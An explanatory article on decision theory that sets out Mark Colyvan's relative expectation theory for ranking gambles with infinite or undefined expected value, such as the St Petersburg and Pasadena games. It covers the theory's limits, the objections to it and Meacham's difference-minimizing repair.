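# Colyvan's relative expectation theory for gambles with infinite or undefined expected value

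## Games that expected value cannot rank

Relative expectation theory is a rule for choosing between gambles, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The standard advice is to pick the option with the highest expected value. This gives an answer for ordinary gambles, but not for a small family of coin-tossing games whose expected values are infinite or undefined. One of these games can still be plainly better than another because it pays more however the coin lands. Colyvan's rule compares two games by averaging the difference between their payoffs, instead of calculating each game's expected value separately.

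### Expected value in the ordinary case

A *state* is one way the world might turn out, and exactly one state will occur. Each state has a probability, and a gamble gives a payoff in each state. Payoffs are in units of utility, which measure how much the person choosing values an outcome, so a rise from 2 units to 4 matters to her as much as a rise from 102 to 104. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state.

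A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, up to a maximum of two tosses. The player gets 2 units if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it first comes on the second, and nothing if both tosses land tails. These three states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected value is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 0) = 2. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore prefer this gamble to a sure 1.9 units, but will prefer a sure 2.1 units to the gamble. Adding one unit to the payoff in every state raises the expected value to 3, so the rule ranks the improved gamble above the original, as it should.

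A game with finitely many states always has a finite expected value, because a finite list of finite numbers has a finite total, which is the same in any order. When there are infinitely many states and the payoffs grow without limit, the expected value can be infinite or undefined.

### St Petersburg and Petrograd

The St Petersburg game removes the two-toss limit, so tossing continues until the coin lands heads. If the first heads is on toss *n*, the player receives 2^*n* units (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). The chance of this is 1/2^*n*, so every state contributes one unit to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. The payoff itself is always finite and usually small, since the player has a three in four chance of receiving no more than 4 units.

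According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die instead of a coin. Gabriel Cramér simplified it in 1728 and suggested that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, so the twentieth million adds less than the first. This solves the problem when the prizes are money, but not when they are units of utility, which already account for the declining usefulness of money. Philosophers now discuss the utility version.

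Most of the literature has focused on how much a player should pay to play. If the expected value is infinite, a rational player should apparently pay any finite sum for a single game, which strikes nearly everyone as absurd. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, think this conclusion is correct. If the organisers cancelled the game and paid nothing whenever heads had not come up by toss 10, the shortened game would be worth 10 units, and the full game never pays less than the shortened one. The same reasoning applies to a cut-off at toss 1,000 or any later toss, so the full game must be worth more than any finite amount.

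Colyvan's proposal was prompted by games that expected value cannot rank even though one is clearly better. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game wherever the tossing stops, so its prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. But both games have infinite expected value. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* sets out a form of the standard theory that admits infinity as a value, with the usual arithmetic, in which infinity plus one is still infinity. An option is then permissible if no available option has a higher expected value. Neither game has a higher expected value than the other, so both are permissible, and the player may pick St Petersburg.

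The two games would still tie if the extra unit were an extra million. Subtracting one expected value from the other does not help either, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

### The Pasadena game

The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, since its terms add up to a total that grows past every bound, whatever their order. In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) described the Pasadena game, which doesn't have even an infinite expected value. The payoff again depends on the toss *n* on which the coin first lands heads. The player gains 2^*n*/*n* units if *n* is odd and loses 2^*n*/*n* units if *n* is even.

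| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 0.783 |

In each row the 2^*n* in the payoff cancels the 1/2^*n* in the probability and leaves 1/*n*, with a plus sign for odd tosses and a minus sign for even ones. The expected value ought therefore to be the sum of

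1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which mathematicians know as the alternating harmonic series. Add it in the order of the tosses and the running total swings above and below a fixed number by ever smaller amounts. That number is ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The figure of 0.69, which makes the game look modestly attractive, depends on pairing off the gains and losses in one particular way. Added up separately, the probability-weighted gains and losses are each infinite. The losses are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. That last sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The gains also add up to infinity, since each one is larger than the loss that follows it.

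Pair them off differently and the figure changes. Write *S* for the series in toss order, and halve every term to get a series that adds up to half as much:

*S* = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + …

*S*/2 = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Now add the two lines, matching equal fractions. The halves cancel, and so do the sixths. The two quarters combine into −1/2, the two eighths into −1/4. What remains is

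1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

These are the terms of the Pasadena game, each appearing once, with two gains taken for every loss. Their sum is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. More generally, taking *p* gains for every *q* losses gives ln 2 + ½ ln(*p*/*q*). The sum is zero with four losses per gain and negative with five, in which case the game looks like one to refuse.

A series of this kind is *conditionally convergent*, which means it converges, but reordering its terms can change the sum. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that any such series can be rearranged to reach any total. One can reach 1.2, for example, by adding gains until the running total passes 1.2 (1 + 1/3 is enough), then subtracting losses until it drops below (1/2 is enough), and repeating these two steps. The gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so enough of both always remain to cross 1.2 again,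 and the overshoot shrinks towards zero because the terms do. Other orders make the total go to infinity or minus infinity.

For this reason, the usual definition, as Sprenger and Heesen state it in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, gives a game an expected value only if the sum is still finite when every payoff is counted as positive. The Pasadena game fails that test, so its expected value is undefined, rather than zero or infinite. Expected value alone therefore can't rank the game above or below a sure gain of 1 unit, or a sure loss of 1,000.

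### The dropped cards

The natural reply is that toss order is the right order because the first toss comes first, so we should accept 0.69.

Nover and Hájek answer with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Someone writes the terms of the game on a stack of cards, with the payoff for heads on toss 1 on the top card, the payoff for heads on toss 2 on the next, and so on. The cards fall on the floor, and whoever picks them up stacks them in a different order. The game has not changed, because each card is a conditional promise (if this happens, you get that) and the set of promises is the same in any order. But a player who calculates the expected value by going down the stack will now get a different answer, or no answer.

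Tossing isn't essential to the game either. In a version described in the same encyclopedia entry, the player throws a single dart at a line from 0 to 1 instead of tossing a coin. A hit in the first half counts as heads on toss 1, a hit in the next quarter counts as heads on toss 2, and so on. The probabilities and payoffs are exactly those of the Pasadena game, but one throw decides the result, so the possible outcomes have no order in time.

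Baker (2007) rejects this conclusion in *Putting Expectations in Order*, arguing that decision theory is and should be sensitive to order, and that its real fault here is giving several conflicting verdicts. The dart version seems to pose a serious difficulty for any view on which the toss sequence itself fixes the value, since a player offered a choice between the coin and dart versions would have no evident reason to prefer either.

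### Better, but by what measure?

The Altadena game, also from Nover and Hájek, pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state, so it is better whatever the Pasadena game is worth. Its first five payoffs are 3, −1, 11/3, −3 and 37/5, where Pasadena has 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and 32/5. Added in toss order, Altadena's probability-weighted payoffs come to 1 + ln 2, about 1.69. But the weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity, as they do in the Pasadena game, so Altadena's expected value is also undefined.

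The principle that favours Altadena is *state-wise dominance*. One gamble dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state of positive probability. Petrograd dominates St Petersburg, and Altadena dominates Pasadena. Few principles of choice look safer. Expected value gives the same ranking as dominance whenever the expected values are finite, as in the two-toss example above, but not for these games. Sprenger and Heesen cite a 2008 result by Terrence Fine showing that a standard set of axioms for expected utility even allows a person to prefer Pasadena to Altadena.

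Adding dominance to the theory as an extra rule would rank these two pairs, but the remedy is limited. Dominance cannot rank two games if one pays more in every state except a single state where it pays less, however improbable that state is and however small the difference in payoff there.

The games therefore raise two questions that are easy to confuse: what one game is worth, and which of two games is better. Assigning a number to every game would answer both, and Kenny Easwaran tries to supply one for the Pasadena game by proposing that it is worth ln 2. But the second question may have an answer even when the first has none. We can be sure that the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by one unit without knowing what either is worth, and Colyvan's rule makes use of this.

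Hájek and Nover, in *Perplexing expectations* (2006), consider Pasadena more troublesome than St Petersburg in several respects. This seems right about what the games are worth, since "more than any finite amount" is a strange price for St Petersburg but still gives some guidance, while expected value theory gives none for Pasadena. The theory does about equally badly with both games when each is compared with a version that pays one unit more.

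### Why not ignore such games?

No casino offers these games. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank could cover the payoffs. A philosopher might reasonably conclude that expected value is fine for real choices and that the games are only of academic interest.

The usual answer is that the games needn't be real to cause trouble, because a small credence (degree of confidence) in them is enough. Hájek and Michael Smithson, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example of choosing between pizza and Chinese food for dinner. The diner weighs up outcomes such as burnt pizza, perfect pizza and over-spiced noodles, and the choice ought to be straightforward. But suppose she gives some minute probability to the evening's ending in a Pasadena game, say one in a billion if she orders pizza.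 The expected value of pizza then includes a billionth of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …. Even after division by a billion, the gains and losses each add up to infinity, so the value of the ordinary pizza outcomes can't make the total well defined. If Chinese food carries a similar chance, it has no expected value either, and she can't choose her dinner by comparing the two. With the St Petersburg game in place of Pasadena, both dinners would have infinite expected value and would tie.

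Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, gives two reasons to doubt that an agent must give such a game any credence. First, she may know that a physical law rules the game out, and so know that nobody will ever play it. On the view that a person's evidence includes everything she knows, the game's probability is then zero. Second, even if it is overconfident to give zero probability to any particular outcome, such as a gain of a trillion units, it may not be overconfident to give zero probability to a whole infinite schedule of payoffs and chances. Wilkinson therefore finds the argument from mere possibility inconclusive, and puts more weight on a model of the distant future in which isolated clusters of civilisation multiply and die out. In that model, the total value of the future, which may be positive or negative, has a probability distribution with no expected value,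 so the problem arises even if nobody offers a bet.

A more drastic way to get rid of these games is to deny that utility can grow without limit. If there is a ceiling on how good an outcome can be and a floor on how bad, every gamble has a finite expected value and even the diner's problem disappears. Sprenger and Heesen defend this view, arguing that without a ceiling, a rational person should give up a long and happy life for a one in 10^100 chance of something sufficiently better, even though she would otherwise lose everything she values. Nover and Hájek reject both the restriction to bounded utility and the proposal to confine decision theory to finitely many states. Sprenger and Heesen admit that a ceiling can seem to change the subject, since the original puzzle gave its payoffs directly in utility. For someone who accepts one anyway, Petrograd and Altadena have higher ordinary expected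 values than the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games, respectively, provided the extra payoff still adds some utility in every state.

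## Ranking gambles by the expected difference in their payoffs

In *No Expectations* (2006), his first response to the Pasadena game, Colyvan argued that the game points to a limitation of standard decision theory. He kept expected value but added dominance reasoning, which he said largely overcomes the limitation by giving correct results where expected value gives none, as in the choice between the Altadena and Pasadena games.

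Dominance doesn't help decide whether to play Pasadena at all, because the game pays more than nothing in some states and less than nothing in others. Colyvan called this decision problem "ill-posed". Hájek and Nover, who report his argument in *Perplexing expectations*, reject it and give several reasons for thinking the problem well posed. They concede that the current axioms, the conditions that decision theory places on a rational person's preferences, leave the answer indeterminate. But it would be odd to call the problem ill-posed when every outcome has a definite probability and payoff, and anyone offered the game has to accept or decline it.

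As Hájek and Nover explain in *Complex Expectations* (2008), Fine's 2008 result is that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with the standard axioms. A person could, for example, value Pasadena at 100 units, Altadena at 5 and St Petersburg at 1. Hájek and Nover treat this as a reductio, a proof that a theory must be wrong because of what it implies, and call for new axioms, though one could also find it reassuring that the games cause no contradiction and people may value them as they like. Hájek and Nover are right at least about the ranking, because the person just described would choose Pasadena over Altadena and end up one unit worse off however the coin landed.

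An axiom requiring her to respect dominance would forbid that choice. Colyvan's next proposal also forbids it, and ranks many pairs of games that dominance can't rank.

### Subtract first, then add

In *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), Colyvan proposed a single rule for both jobs. Suppose that in state *i*, which has probability *p*ᵢ, gamble A pays *a*ᵢ and gamble B pays *b*ᵢ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule, the *relative expectation* of A over B is

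REU(A, B) = *p*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *p*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + *p*₃(*a*₃ − *b*₃) + …

and it is rational to choose A over B if and only if this total is positive. (REU is short for "relative expected utility".) Meacham spells out that the sum must come to the same total in every order, and that otherwise the relative expectation is undefined. He also lets the total be infinite, which he describes as a slight extension of Colyvan's theory.

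Meacham sees the rule as another way of comparing expected values. The standard theory adds up each gamble's probability-weighted payoffs and then takes the difference between the totals, whereas Colyvan takes the probability-weighted difference in each state and then adds up those differences. Both methods give the same result when the totals are finite, but Colyvan's can also compare St Petersburg with Petrograd, because it avoids subtracting infinity from infinity. Petrograd pays one unit more in each state, so its relative expectation over St Petersburg is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. The relative expectation of Altadena over Pasadena is also 1, by the same sum.

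Dominance already ranks those two pairs, but it can't rank Pasadena against a game that pays 0.2 units less than Pasadena if the first toss is heads and one unit more otherwise.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena | Amended game | Difference | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1 | 0.125 |
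| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 37/5 | 1 | 0.03125 |

The last column starts with a loss of 0.1, and the gains after it add up to 0.5, so the amended game is better than Pasadena by 0.4. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, make the same changes to St Petersburg, giving payoffs of 1.8, 5, 9, 17 and so on, and also get 0.4. The results must match because the original game's payoffs cancel in the subtraction.

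The Stanford Encyclopedia has a more extreme example, the Petrogradskij game. It matches Petrograd except when the first heads comes on toss 100, where it pays one unit less than St Petersburg instead of one unit more. That is a swing of two units in a state with probability 1/2^100, so the relative expectation over St Petersburg falls from 1 to 1 − 1/2^99. (The entry prints 1 − 1/2^100, which would be right if the two games paid the same on toss 100.)

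The entry's reason for this verdict is that the Petrogradskij player is almost certain to do better, but near-certainty doesn't determine the ranking under Colyvan's rule. Suppose the shortfall on toss 100 were 2^101 units instead of one. The player would still be almost certain to come out one unit ahead, but that one state would now contribute −2 to the sum. The relative expectation would be about −1, so the rule would favour St Petersburg. Someone who accepts expected value for ordinary gambles should be content with this, since there too an improbable huge loss can outweigh a probable small gain.

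### Fitting the comparisons together

When both gambles have finite expected values, the relative expectation is the difference between them. The two-toss game described earlier has an expected value of 2. Compared with a sure 1.9 units, its payoffs differ by 0.1, 2.1 and −1.9 in the three states. Weighted by probability, these differences add up to 0.05 + 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.1, which equals 2 − 1.9. The same holds with infinitely many states, because two sums that are each finite in every order can be subtracted term by term. In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2019) aims to turn an amended form of Colyvan's theory into a "conservative extension" of expected utility theory, one that adds verdicts without overturning any that expected utility theory already gives.

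The rule also ranks a gamble above any gamble it dominates. If A dominates B, none of the differences is negative and at least one state with positive probability contributes a gain, so the total must be positive. Meacham's extension matters here because the total may be infinite. For example, a game paying twice as much as St Petersburg (4, 8, 16 and so on) dominates the original, but the weighted differences are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite total. A version of the rule that accepted only finite totals would fail to rank these two games.

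Comparisons also add up along a chain. In any state, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. So if REU(A, B) and REU(B, C) are both finite,

REU(A, C) = REU(A, B) + REU(B, C).

Altadena beats the amended game by 1.2 units if the first toss is heads and ties with it otherwise, so its relative expectation over the amended game is 0.6. The amended game is 0.4 better than Pasadena, and Altadena is 1 better than Pasadena, which is the sum of these two figures. Preferences based on relative expectations can't form a cycle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the three relative expectations would all be positive, but they would have to add up to the relative expectation of A over itself, which is zero.

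The ranking is still transitive when relative expectations are infinite, provided that A's relative expectation over B and B's over C are both positive. If A's relative expectation over B is positive, whether finite or infinite, then the probability-weighted amounts by which A pays less than B have a finite sum. The same is true of B and C. A's total shortfall against C is at most the sum of these two shortfalls, so A's relative expectation over C exists and is also positive.

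### One unit better than infinity

Vallentyne and Lauwers defend the claim that Petrograd is one unit better than St Petersburg even though both are infinitely valuable. They argue that calling a gamble infinitely valuable means only that it is better than any gamble of finite value, and that two gambles can both meet that description without being equally good.

One gamble is *n* units more valuable than another if it is as good as the other would be with *n* units added to every payoff. This definition requires no arithmetic on infinity. For the amended St Petersburg game, *n* is 0.4. Adding 0.4 to each ordinary St Petersburg payoff gives 2.4, 4.4, 8.4 and so on, while the amended game pays 1.8, 5, 9 and so on. The amended game now pays 0.6 less if the first toss is heads and 0.6 more otherwise. Each case has probability 1/2, so the relative expectation is zero and the two gambles are equally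 good. Someone holding a ticket for the ordinary game should therefore pay up to 0.4 units to exchange it for a ticket to the amended game. This does not determine the price of either ticket by itself.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) aims to both rank gambles like the St Petersburg game and give them numerical expected values, on the ground that other theories with unbounded utility only rank them. It uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, so adding one to an infinite number gives a larger one. If ω is such a number, the St Petersburg game is worth log₂(ω), and a one-half chance of playing it is worth half of that. Relative expectation theory also ranks playing for certain above the one-half chance, but the expected difference is infinite, so the theory can't represent one as worth twice as much as the other.

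### Pasadena against nothing

Setting a price on a gamble means comparing it with sure amounts. Colyvan's rule can make some of these comparisons, since a sure amount is a gamble that pays the same in every state. If infinite totals are allowed, the St Petersburg gamble has an infinite relative expectation over any finite sure amount. The rule therefore doesn't resolve the original St Petersburg paradox, because it still recommends paying any finite sum to play.

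The relative expectation of the Pasadena game over a sure payoff of zero is undefined. Subtracting zero leaves each payoff unchanged, so the calculation is the same as for Pasadena's expected value, which is also undefined. Replacing the zero with a sure gain of 5 units or a sure loss of 1,000 doesn't help, because after subtracting a fixed amount from every payoff, the probability-weighted gains and losses still both have infinite totals.

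Two options are not equally good just because the relative expectation of one over the other is undefined. Pasadena and Altadena both have an undefined relative expectation over doing nothing. If that made each of them as good as doing nothing, they would be as good as each other, but Altadena is better than Pasadena by one unit. Suppose a person may play Altadena, play Pasadena or do nothing. In Meacham's statement of the theory, an option is impermissible if its relative expectation over some alternative is negative, and permissible if it is zero or more over every alternative. Pasadena is impermissible because Altadena is available. Neither condition applies to Altadena or to doing nothing, so the theory does not determine which of those she should choose.

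Meacham considers this a milder worry than others about the theory, because it isn't obvious what the right advice would be. There is also some reason to be wary of filling the gap by placing a value on a gamble with undefined expectation. McCutcheon observes in the 2018 version of his paper that doing so exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of trades that she finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

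Two trades are enough to give her a sure loss. Suppose she owns a ticket for Pasadena, values it at ln 2, or about 0.69, and sells it for 0.70. The coin is then tossed out of her sight, and a dealer who knows the result tells her only which group of states it falls in. The first group contains just toss 1, with a payoff of 2. The second contains tosses 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, with an expected payoff of about 1.09. The dealer can always group the next loss with enough later gains to bring the group's expected payoff above 1, because the gains never run out. Whichever group she hears, she will buy the ticket back for 1 unit. She then has the ticket she started with and is 0.30 units poorer.

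No grouping can make a finite relative expectation, such as Altadena's 1 over Pasadena, lower than the figures for all the groups, because it is an average of those figures. But McCutcheon adds that even people who follow Colyvan's rule become incoherent over time if they assign infinite expectation to a gamble they face. In the St Petersburg game, for example, the player always wins a finite amount, so on learning the amount she would give it up, plus a fee, for a new ticket.

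### "If" or "if and only if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Colyvan the rule that A is better than B if and only if A's relative expectation over B is positive. All the rankings above need only the "if" part. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that part for gambles defined on the same states, but reject the "only if" part as too strong.

The difference matters when the relative expectation is undefined. With "if" alone, the theory does not rank such a pair, but some other consideration may. Adding "only if" means that neither gamble is better, whatever the other considerations. That would rule out preferring Pasadena to a sure loss of 1,000 units, and even preferring Altadena to Pasadena when a separate coin decides each game.

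The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a further case, due to Martin Peterson, in which the prizes include tickets to play the St Petersburg game. In the Leningradskij game, the player wins a ticket in addition to the usual payoff if the first heads comes on toss 2. In the Leningrad game, she wins it if the first heads comes on toss 3. Otherwise the two games pay the same. Leningradskij seems clearly better, since it gives a 1/4 chance of the ticket instead of a 1/8 chance. But it is infinitely better in one state and infinitely worse in another, so the relative expectation is undefined. The "if and only if" version of Colyvan's rule therefore implies that Leningradskij is not better. The "if" version only fails to establish that it is better, which is a much less serious problem.

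Vallentyne and Lauwers drop "only if" for a different reason. They think stronger principles can rank some of the remaining pairs. Their example is a game that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff for the same toss, so it pays 4 units if the first heads comes on toss 1, 2 units on toss 2, 32/3 on toss 3 and 12 on toss 4. The difference between this game and St Petersburg is the Pasadena game, so the relative expectation is undefined. They nevertheless judge the combined game better than St Petersburg by ln 2, because that is the weak expectation of the difference (the number to which its average over many independent plays converges in probability). Anyone who thinks Pasadena has no value will probably resist that step, but "only if" would rule out the ranking regardless of the argument for it.

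Colyvan's later assessment fits the weaker reading better. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, he and Hájek conclude that relative expectation theory goes some way towards solving these problems but doesn't solve all of them.

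## Where the comparison depends on how states are matched

In most of the comparisons so far, the same coin tosses determine the payoffs of both games. Suppose instead that Altadena and Pasadena are played with separate coins. Altadena still seems one unit better, but Colyvan's rule no longer ranks it above Pasadena. State-wise dominance doesn't either, because Altadena may now pay −1 while Pasadena pays 2.

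### Separate coins

With two coins, a state has to specify both results, such as "Altadena's first heads comes on toss 3 and Pasadena's on toss 1", which has probability 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. The difficulty already arises in the states where Pasadena's coin lands heads on the first toss and Pasadena pays 2.

| Altadena's first heads on toss | Probability | Altadena | Pasadena | Difference | Probability × difference |
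|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/8 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 11/3 | 2 | 5/3 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 1/32 | −3 | 2 | −5 | −0.156 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 37/5 | 2 | 27/5 | 0.084 |

For an odd toss *m*, the last column is half of 1/*m* − 1/2^*m*. For an even toss, it is minus half of 1/*m* + 1/2^*m*. The 1/2^*m* terms have a finite sum, but the 1/*m* terms sum to infinity over the odd tosses and also over the even tosses. The gains and losses in this one group of states therefore each total infinity, so the relative expectation of Altadena over Pasadena is undefined. Meacham finds this implausible, because a game that is preferable when both games use the same coin should still be preferable when they use separate coins. Raising Altadena's bonus from one unit to a million would not change this result, and Petrograd and St Petersburg have the same problem on separate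 coins.

For ordinary gambles, the comparison doesn't depend on how states are matched. Take two tickets that each pay 10 units if a fair coin lands heads. If they depend on the same coin, the difference between their payoffs is always zero. If they depend on separate coins, one ticket is ahead by 10 a quarter of the time and behind by 10 a quarter of the time, so its probability-weighted gain of 2.5 and loss of 2.5 cancel. Changing how the payoffs of two gambles line up always changes the total gain and the total loss by the same amount, so gain minus loss stays the same as long as one of the totals is finite. When both are infinite, gain minus loss is undefined.

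### Identifying states of equal probability

Colyvan and Hájek address a related worry about gambles that seem to have no states in common. In their example, one bet pays $5 if a coin lands heads and another pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. They suggest treating states with the same probability as the same state in the calculation. Heads and an even number then count as one state, in which the die bet pays $1 more. The bets tie in the other state, so the die bet is ahead by $0.50 overall, which is the difference between the expected values of $3 and $2.50.

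The same device seems to work when the games use separate coins. "Altadena's first heads comes on toss 3" and "Pasadena's first heads comes on toss 3" both have probability 1/8, so we can match them, and we can do the same for every other toss. The difference in payoff is then 1 for every matched pair.

One of Meacham's two objections is that the answer depends on describing each game's states separately, which no one has to do. The coin and the die together have four possible results, and the two coins have a pair of results for every pair of tosses. When the states are described jointly in this way, the relative expectation is undefined again.

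The other is that a tiny change in the probabilities leaves no equally probable states to match. Suppose Altadena's coin has a 0.501 chance of giving its first heads on toss 1 and a 0.249 chance on toss 2, with the later probabilities unchanged. This moves 0.001 of probability from a payoff of −1 to a payoff of 3, which should make Altadena better than before by 0.004. Neither of the first two states now has an equally probable partner, so equal-probability matching gives no answer. The example changes only two probabilities because even a slight bias towards heads on every toss would make a large difference, giving Altadena an ordinary finite expected value.

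### Choices that change the probabilities

Colyvan's formula also assumes that each state has the same probability whichever gamble the person picks. In an example from Meacham, a bettor chooses between a big bet, which wins 2 units on tails and loses 2 on heads, and a small bet, which wins or loses 1. Her friend Smith tosses the coin. If she takes the big bet, Smith will hear about it and use a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. If she takes the small bet, Smith will use a fair coin.

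The big bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the small one has an expected value of zero, so the standard theory recommends the big bet. The relative expectation has no clear value, because the formula needs a single probability for tails. Using 1/2 gives a relative expectation of 0 and using 2/3 gives 1/3, neither of which matches the true difference of 2/3. In Meacham's statement of the theory, the rule doesn't apply when the choice affects the probabilities of the states. This limitation is more awkward than the one about separate coins, because expected value handles this case without difficulty.

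One way out is to choose states that the bettor can't influence. A state could specify how the coin would land if she took the big bet and also how it would land if she took the small one. If the two results are independent, there are four states:

| If she took the big bet | If she took the small bet | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 1/3 | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 1/3 | 3 |
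| Heads | Tails | 1/6 | −3 |
| Heads | Heads | 1/6 | −1 |

The weighted differences add up to 2/3, as they should. Meacham accepts that the worry does not arise for causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. But the new states pair every result under one choice with every result under the other, just as separate coins do. If Smith used one coin for Altadena and another for Pasadena, the relative expectation would be undefined again.

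### Tickets to another game

Colyvan's rule also fails to rank Peterson's Leningrad games, described earlier, where the bonus is a St Petersburg ticket on toss 2 (Leningradskij) or toss 3 (Leningrad). The rule might seem to fail because the ticket is treated as an infinite prize. A ticket always pays a finite amount, so perhaps the states should also specify what it pays.

Suppose the ticket's own game ends on toss *k* and pays 2^*k*. The probability that this happens and the main game ends on toss 2 is 1/4 × 1/2^*k*. Leningradskij is then ahead by 2^*k*, which contributes 1/4 to the relative expectation for every *k*. The probability that the main game ends on toss 3 instead is 1/8 × 1/2^*k*. Leningradskij is then behind by 2^*k*, which contributes −1/8 for every *k*. The gains are 1/4 + 1/4 + … and the losses are 1/8 + 1/8 + …, so both sums are infinite. Adding one loss after each gain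 sends the total to infinity, and adding three losses after each gain sends it to minus infinity. Replacing the ticket with its final payoffs removes the infinite prizes but leaves the relative expectation undefined.

Paul Bartha's theory of relative utilities approaches infinite prizes through ratios. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, applied it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The relative utility of *x* compares its distance from a base point *z* with the distance of some other outcome *y* from the same base point:

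(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*z*)) / (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)).

If *x*, *y* and *z* have utilities of 10, 20 and 0, the difference in utility between *x* and *z* is 0.5 times the difference between *y* and *z*. If we measure value against the St Petersburg ticket, a 1/4 chance of the ticket should presumably count for twice as much as a 1/8 chance, which gives the ranking we want for the Leningrad games.

Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, used relative utilities to compare gambles without well-defined values. To evaluate Petrograd, for instance, the player considers a lottery between St Petersburg and a game that always pays two units more, and asks what chance of the better game would make the lottery preferable to Petrograd. Meacham objects that payoffs and probabilities alone don't determine this chance, so the theory needs further information about the player's preferences. The Stanford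 Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that two lotteries can have the same relative utility even though one is strictly preferred. Colyvan and Hájek think that Bartha's theory also solves only some of the problems.

### Matching worst with worst and best with best

Meacham's own repair keeps the idea of averaging differences but stops using states to decide which payoffs to subtract. Draw a line from 0 to 1 for each gamble and lay out its payoffs along the line from worst to best, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Then subtract one gamble's payoff from the other's at every point and take the average. If *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the payoffs of A and B at point *x*, the result is

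∫₀¹ (*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) d*x*.

Meacham calls this approach difference minimizing, because no other way of matching the payoffs leaves a smaller total gap between them. Pasadena has no worst or best payoff, but its payoffs still have an order. Its losses have a total probability of 1/3, so they fill the first third of the line. These are the stretches around the middle:

| Stretch of the line | Pasadena | Altadena | Difference |
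|---|---|---|---|
| 1/48 to 1/12 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| 1/12 to 1/3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5/6 to 23/24 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1 |

Every other stretch also gives a difference of 1, so Altadena is better by one unit. Whether the games share a coin doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only each game's payoffs and their probabilities. With the slightly altered coin, Altadena is better by 1.004. The calculation also gives the correct result for the two bets on Smith's coin. The big bet is behind by 1 on the first third of the line, ahead by 3 on the next sixth and ahead by 1 on the remaining half, so it is better by 2/3 on average.

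Meacham's calculation agrees with Colyvan's whenever Colyvan's relative expectation is defined, even if it is infinite. Re-matching the payoffs takes equal amounts off the total gain and the total loss, which can't change the balance if one of them is finite. Meacham's calculation therefore adds rankings without reversing any of Colyvan's. It still doesn't rank the Pasadena game against a sure payoff of zero. For such cases, Meacham's final theory adds principal values, which assign values to some games with undefined expectations.

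The method also satisfies two principles about probabilities and payoffs. Under *stochastic equivalence*, gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good, so the coin and dart versions of Pasadena are equally good. Under *stochastic dominance*, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls stochastic dominance an extremely modest principle, because it only requires preferring a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one. He thinks it has considerably firmer support than the rule of maximising expected value.

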